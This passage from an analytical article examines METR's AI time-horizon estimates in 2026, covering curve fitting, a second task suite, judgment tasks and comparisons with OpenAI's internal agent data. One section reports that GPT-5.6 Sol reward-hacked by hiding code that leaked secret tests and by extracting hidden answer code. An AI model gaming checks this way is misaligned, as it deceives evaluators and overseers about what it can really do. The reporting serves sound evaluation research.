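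The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR tried 11 alternatives, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were shorter than the official figure. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A curve with the same slope for every model did best. The official method estimates a separate slope for each model, but the data are apparently too thin for that.

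METR also tried counting every task listed as longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons don't come merely from a few tasks with exaggerated lengths. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these decisions, often a factor of two in either direction.

By April, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite took people more than about 30 hours, so very few tasks could show where an agent with a 16-hour horizon started to fail.

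The page also had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says that its capacity is limited and that the page isn't a complete record of the most capable models. A trend line based on the page therefore includes only the best models that METR had time to test.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of reward hacking

In June 2026, a dispute over what counts as a pass made the problem much worse. METR usually runs each task six times. Software and people then flag runs that look like reward hacking, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. This step normally makes little difference to the trend, but it made a very large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple loop of thinking and acting.

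In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

From the same runs, METR estimates Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if it counts the cheating attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The second estimate is at least 24 times the first, or about 4.6 doublings, which would normally represent well over a year of progress.

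The lower figure probably understates the agent's ability, because it counts every cheating attempt as a failure even though the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. An accurate measurement would require rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed, but the agent could find others, and METR notes that the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

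The case also casts some doubt on other models' horizons. Undetected cheating counts as a pass. A few extra passes on long tasks can add dozens of hours to a strong model's horizon, as the two-point example shows. Weak models gain less from cheating on long tasks because their horizons are much shorter. Reward hacking can therefore make the trend steeper even if METR catches most of it.

### The second suite

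On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's second time-horizon suite (TH2). Its tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Frontier time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so they grow about tenfold a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

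If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached Cotra's 80th-percentile end-of-year forecast when OpenAI released it in September. The comparison is rough because her forecast was about the old suite.

The new tasks are hard enough to measure models better than the current best, but they worsen the old suite's problem with human completion times, because METR mostly estimated those times instead of measuring them. Measuring is slow and expensive for tasks this long. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes three working weeks of labor, and only about half of the attempts in the earlier suites succeeded.

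An error in these estimates would change the doubling time as well as the horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 in November 2025. An increase to 40 hours in ten months is 2.9 doublings, or one every 3.4 months, which is close to METR's figure. But if people need only half as long for the longest tasks as METR's estimates imply, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is 5.2 months. We can't tell from the models' results which doubling time is right.

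The doubling time also depends on the starting point. It is about 4.0 months if measured from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but 2.8 months if measured from the seven hours that model achieved on private tasks. Fitting a line to many models smooths out such differences, but it can't remove an error that the newest, longest tasks all share.

METR also tracks a capability index, MCI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, shows a break in the trend, while MCI and Epoch's index do not. In a research note of December 5, METR proposed that this difference arises because models vary in how well they use additional output tokens.

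Perplexity measures prediction one token at a time, so a model can't improve its score by writing more, whereas on most benchmarks it can work through the problem at length before it answers. If newer models predict text much better but gain less from each extra token they write, perplexity could improve suddenly while the indexes stayed on their old trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, a sudden improvement in perplexity is a poor guide to how fast agents are improving.

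### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also tested work that a program can't score. Companies have improved their models at coding and math through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check each answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If agents improve quickly only at checkable work, a suite of checkable tasks will overstate their general improvement.

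In one of METR's tasks, models had to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The newest models are better at the design task. METR describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is compatible with the finding that none of the designs was useful, because a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. The rating also depends on the opinions of METR's staff, who know what METR needs. Another laboratory might have found some of the designs useful.

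METR had already begun to use such tasks before the new suite appeared. For its evaluation of Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Answers are checked against those human ratings, so the result can only be as reliable as the ratings.

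There are too few judgment tasks to support a trend line like the one for software, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and said much more work was needed. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is obvious progress, but it has no unit, so it can't be converted into doublings of the time horizon.

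### What agents do inside AI companies

Company records offer a check on the trend because they cover the work employees actually give to agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two days before METR's update, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

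Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. With the typical slope of METR's curves, tasks would normally have to differ 16-fold in length to produce a gap that large. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, but either way a single horizon for "research" hides how much success varies between kinds of task.

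OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to check. A pass rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of between two and three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week is about 15 times as long.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam used this gap to argue against the forecasts. He compared OpenAI's data, and similar data that Google published about Gemini 4 Argon, with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For the extrapolated horizons, he converted scores on Epoch's index into hours and also used *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI progress accelerates sharply. All of his comparisons are for tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time.

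| Extrapolated 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| From Epoch's index, for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| From Epoch's index, for the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal reports an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

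The first row of the table is the fairest comparison because it uses the same models. The second compares an estimate for the best available model with what employees' agents achieved, which makes the gap four times as large. Naam received the objection that the index might not be the best measure, and converting its scores to hours is indeed least reliable for the newest models.

However, METR's own measurement gives nearly the same result as Naam's first row, without using the index. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the typical slope implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 30 to 40 times as long as OpenAI's 12 to 16 minutes.

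Another objection is that some of the tasks employees hand over are impossible, which would lower the pass rate for any agent or person. This can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, an agent would have to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would cut its 80% horizon to a little less than half. If a fifth were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon at all. So a moderate share of impossible tasks can explain part of the 33-fold gap, and a larger share could explain nearly all of it. At 50% success, where impossible tasks matter much less, the gap is still about 15-fold.

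Critics also told Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its employees' tasks. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic can't settle the question either. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Much of the gap is unsurprising, because METR has always described its tasks as self-contained work for someone new to a project. It had also already found a much shorter horizon on SWE-bench Verified when maintainers reviewed the work than when tests graded it. Naam accepts that METR understands this difference and is working on it. His criticism therefore applies most to people who read a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work, or who use such numbers directly in forecasts of automated research.

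His claim that real progress is much slower than the trend is less certain. Going from 23% to 46% in seven months is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. At METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, that is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. This is close to the 3.6 months on METR's chart, although the horizon itself is far shorter.

This rough estimate could be too high or too low. Employees choose which tasks to hand over, and they may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn to avoid tasks that agents tend to fail, which would exaggerate it. Naam's slower growth comes from the 80% horizon, which depends on how often agents fail short, routine tasks. Both measurements could be right, because agents could double their success on three-hour tasks while failing almost as many 15-minute ones as before.
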